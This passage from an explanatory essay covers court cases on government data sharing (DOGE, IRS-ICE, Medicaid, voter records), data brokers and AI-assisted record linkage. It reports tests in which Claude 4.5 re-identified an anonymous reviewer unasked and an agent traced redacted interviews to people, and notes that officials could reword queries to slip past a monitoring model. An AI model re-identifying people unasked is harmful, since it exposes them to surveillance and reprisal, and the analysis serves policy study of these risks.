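On 20 October 2026, Cote ruled that OPM had violated the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its requirement to keep records secure. Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026) quotes her finding that the record gave no support for the government's explanation that a modernisation project had prompted the access. (Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the unions.) Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge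 rules* (2026) reports that the court has yet to choose a remedy and that the unions still want DOGE's copies destroyed.

Two unions and a retirees' group, which together represent about 7 million people, made a similar claim about the Social Security Administration. Judge Ellen Hollander restricted DOGE's access in spring 2025. The Supreme Court suspended her order in June, and in April 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it by nine votes to six. The appeals court overturned the order because the groups had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). It did not rule that the access was lawful.

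People harmed by an inference may find the harm hard to show, because they usually don't learn that an official has joined two files and drawn a conclusion about them. Similarly, Adler might never hear why her manager had stopped promoting her.

In January 2026, the government corrected its earlier statements to the court. It admitted that DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through an outside company's server that the agency had not approved, and that the agency could not establish exactly what they had shared. The April ruling did not take these admissions into account, because the appeals court considered only the record that Hollander had when she issued her order. Hollander has since ordered the government to hand over evidence on whether DOGE ignored her orders, and in June she refused to withdraw that demand, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,'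 Judge Says*.

A third group of cases depends on the exception for an agency's own employees. In a suit over access to data at the Labor Department, the health department and the consumer finance bureau, the unions' argument rests largely on whether DOGE staff were employees of those agencies. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that the judge found the facts still in dispute and declined to rule for either side. If an agency can satisfy the Act by hiring the person who wants the records, the exception removes most of the Act's limit on disclosure.

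The D.C. Circuit issued two apparently opposite rulings in the cases over taxpayers' addresses. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains the difference. In February 2026, the court considered only the written agreement between the agencies and found it probably lawful. The judges thought it "crystal clear" that the tax code's exception for criminal investigations covers addresses. They refused to infer a ban on requests for large numbers of people because the statute does not contain one.

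In September, a panel of the court considered what the IRS had actually done and upheld the block on further sharing. The statute requires a request to include the taxpayer's address, but the IRS's procedure had accepted almost anything in the address field. A lower-court judge had remarked that "Don't Care 12345" would have been enough. The statute also limits disclosure to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, but a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 addresses. The government argued that an investigation can begin with a high-level view of an agency's data.

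A Massachusetts judge separately barred ICE and its parent department from looking at or using the addresses they already had. The government appealed, and at an October hearing the appeals judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

**Medicaid files.** A group of states sued in July 2025 to stop the health department from sharing Medicaid enrollees' records with ICE. *CA v. HHS* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, blocked the sharing because the agencies had abandoned their earlier policy without properly explaining why. Judge Vince Chhabria saw nothing categorically unlawful in sharing such records, but he wrote that ICE appeared to have "unfettered access" to information about every Medicaid patient,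 including citizens.

After the agencies published an explanation, the judge let them share six details starting in January 2026: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he called this "clearly authorized by law". He continued to bar them from sharing anything else, including medical information.

That limit proved hard to enforce. In March 2026 the states told the judge that ICE had apparently received forbidden data, and in April the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' records until he had clarified his order, according to Law360's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. In September he ruled that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

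**Voter records.** In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the government broke the law by turning SAVE into a central database of personal records, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. States had been checking voters through the expanded system for about 13 months when she ruled. An appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it.

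The government had less success collecting voter lists it did not already hold. It pressed states for information on millions of voters, but three weeks before the November election the effort had mostly failed and a federal judge had declared it illegal, according to News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026). The states held the lists, so they could stop the transfer by refusing to send them during the legal dispute.

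The tax statute has been the most effective of these rules in court because it specifies what a request must contain and who may receive the answer, so a judge could check what the IRS had done against both. The Privacy Act's general terms, such as "need" and "compatible", have given the government much more to argue about. A detailed statute can also help the government, which won the February case because of the tax code's clause on addresses.

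### Exceptions, delay, data brokers and useful matching

Critics say that the exceptions to purpose rules are broad enough to permit almost any match. American cases partly support them, since the judges who considered the sharing of tax addresses and Medicaid details thought that Congress had authorised at least some of it. But both judges also kept important limits in place, and Congress can narrow the exceptions it has written. The Privacy Act Modernization Act, a bill that Senator Ron Wyden and others introduced in 2025, would tighten the rules on sharing between agencies and raise the penalties for breaking them. Bloch-Wehba also wants independent oversight of agencies, which now approve their own routine uses and matching agreements.

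A more serious weakness is that courts can act too late. The IRS delivered the addresses three months before the first order against it, and a court order cannot undo what officials have already concluded. Cote's final ruling on the personnel files came 21 months after the access began. Judges can act earlier, however. The order that the D.C. Circuit upheld requires the IRS to notify the court before further disclosures, and the IRS may file these notices under seal to protect investigations. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the court's reason, that unlawful disclosures would be "difficult or impossible to remedy". The judges also warned officials that wilful disclosure can bring civil and criminal penalties.

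People can also sue before any data is shared if they know about the plan. In August 2026, nonprofit groups asked a judge in Brooklyn to block a proposal to pass on the personal details of people who receive financial assistance, including their immigration status, according to Law360's *Nonprofits Urge Court To Block HHS From Sharing Aid Data*. Notice is more useful here than it was to the individuals in the earlier examples, because a lawyer can use it to challenge the plan.

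An agency that isn't allowed to get a record from another agency can sometimes buy a similar one. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies have reasoned that the ruling doesn't apply to location data that anyone can buy from a broker. The Privacy Act offers little protection because it governs the files an agency keeps, and an official who searches a broker's database may not be keeping one. In 2023, Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had bought phone location data without following privacy rules. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

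This gap matters more than any other, because purchased data can replace much of what the secrecy laws protect. Marketing files contain addresses, for example, just as tax returns do. But brokers do not sell everything, and ICE presumably asked for tax and Medicaid addresses because the files it could buy were incomplete or out of date. A California law lets residents send one deletion request to all registered brokers, but it helps only the people who ask.

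The strongest argument against strict purpose rules is that joining files often helps the people in them. Britain matches benefit records with energy companies' customer lists, so most households entitled to a discount on their winter bills receive it without applying. The Finnish and Dutch researchers who linked registers could not have asked each person's permission again for every new question. The GDPR already treats research and statistics as compatible with any original purpose, subject to safeguards.

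The European Commission proposed loosening these limits in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is still pending. Research and statistical uses would count as compatible with the original purpose without the Article 6(4) test. The package would also change the definition of personal data, so that a file would not count as personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the people in it. The EU's data protection authorities have urged lawmakers to reject the new definition.

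Experiments with language models give their worry some support. Whether an organisation can identify someone from a file without names depends on its tools, and Li's agent traced redacted interviews to people for less than 50 cents each. If the law followed the evidence, more files would count as personal data as agents became cheaper. If it relied on an organisation's own estimate of what it could do, a clinic file without names might lose legal protection just as it became easier to identify the patients. The research exemption is easier to defend, since researchers publish findings about groups and rarely have a reason to act against one person.

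### One question for any purpose

Purpose rules developed when each match took planning. Somebody had to name the files, write a program and run it, and the 1988 law could require an agreement because there was a distinct project to describe. The IRS's script could find addresses and do nothing else. A language model with access to joined files has no built-in purpose. An official could ask it which families qualify for a heating discount, and a minute later which of them seem to have an undeclared partner. The second question needs no new program and may not look like a new project to anyone.

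A model may also draw a forbidden inference while answering a permitted question. In Ko and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous reviewer to a named customer in most cases when the user had asked only an ordinary business question. A rule about the user's purpose would not have prevented this, because the purpose was legitimate, but an instruction to the model mostly prevented it.

The German court's approach suits such tools better, because it regulates what the analysis can produce as well as what officials intend. Lawmakers could, for example, let a model count households but not return names, or bar it from using medical files, though these limits would work only as long as someone maintained them.

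Agencies that log each query can also check its purpose afterwards. The best evidence on whether this works comes from the FBI, whose agents may search certain foreign intelligence data for information about Americans. In 2021 and 2022, the FBI changed its software so that agents had to choose to include this data, and it required them to write a justification and get approval for large batches of searches. According to annual reports by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the number of searches fell from about 3.4 million in the year to November 2021 to about 204,000 in the next. Excluding about 1.9 million earlier searches that concerned one hacking campaign, the number still fell by more than four fifths.

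A court opinion released in 2023 described an FBI search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, only a handful of whom had the required foreign connection. Auditors could find the misuse because the FBI logged its searches and lawyers from outside the bureau reviewed samples of them. But the logs did not stop the agent from running the search, and the court learned of it only later.

The DOGE cases show how easily an agency can lose such controls. OPM gave 20 people administrator-level permissions without giving them the required privacy training, and gave them far more access than their work needed, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). Administrators can often bypass or alter logs. The Social Security Administration admitted to a worse failure, because once the data had reached an outside server, the agency's own records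 no longer showed what had gone there.

Models might make logs more informative, because a question in plain language often reveals why somebody joined records, while a database command shows which columns they joined. A second model could read every question and pass doubtful ones to a person. Human auditors could not read millions of searches themselves. No public study appears to have tested this on government queries, and an official who knew about the check could reword a question to sound innocent.

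### When the supplier sets the limit

A company that supplies a model can also restrict its use by contract. Anthropic tried to do so with the Pentagon in 2026, seeking assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

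The dispute was partly about the inferences described here. In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI can assemble this scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a very large scale, and that the law has not caught up. The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the model for every lawful purpose. It has a reasonable point that elected lawmakers, not a contractor, should decide what the government may do, but that point is weakest for purchased data, where lawmakers have left the question open.

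The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

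Other suppliers may accept written limits. In March, OpenAI published language from its Pentagon agreement that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Outsiders cannot easily check how the military applies this language to classified work, and words such as "deliberate" could allow a model to identify people while doing something else.

A supplier's refusal also affects only its own model. An agency can use a competitor's model or run an open-weight one on its own computers, and two open-weight models were among the best in Wen and Li's tests. The agency doesn't need a model to join files that share an identity number.
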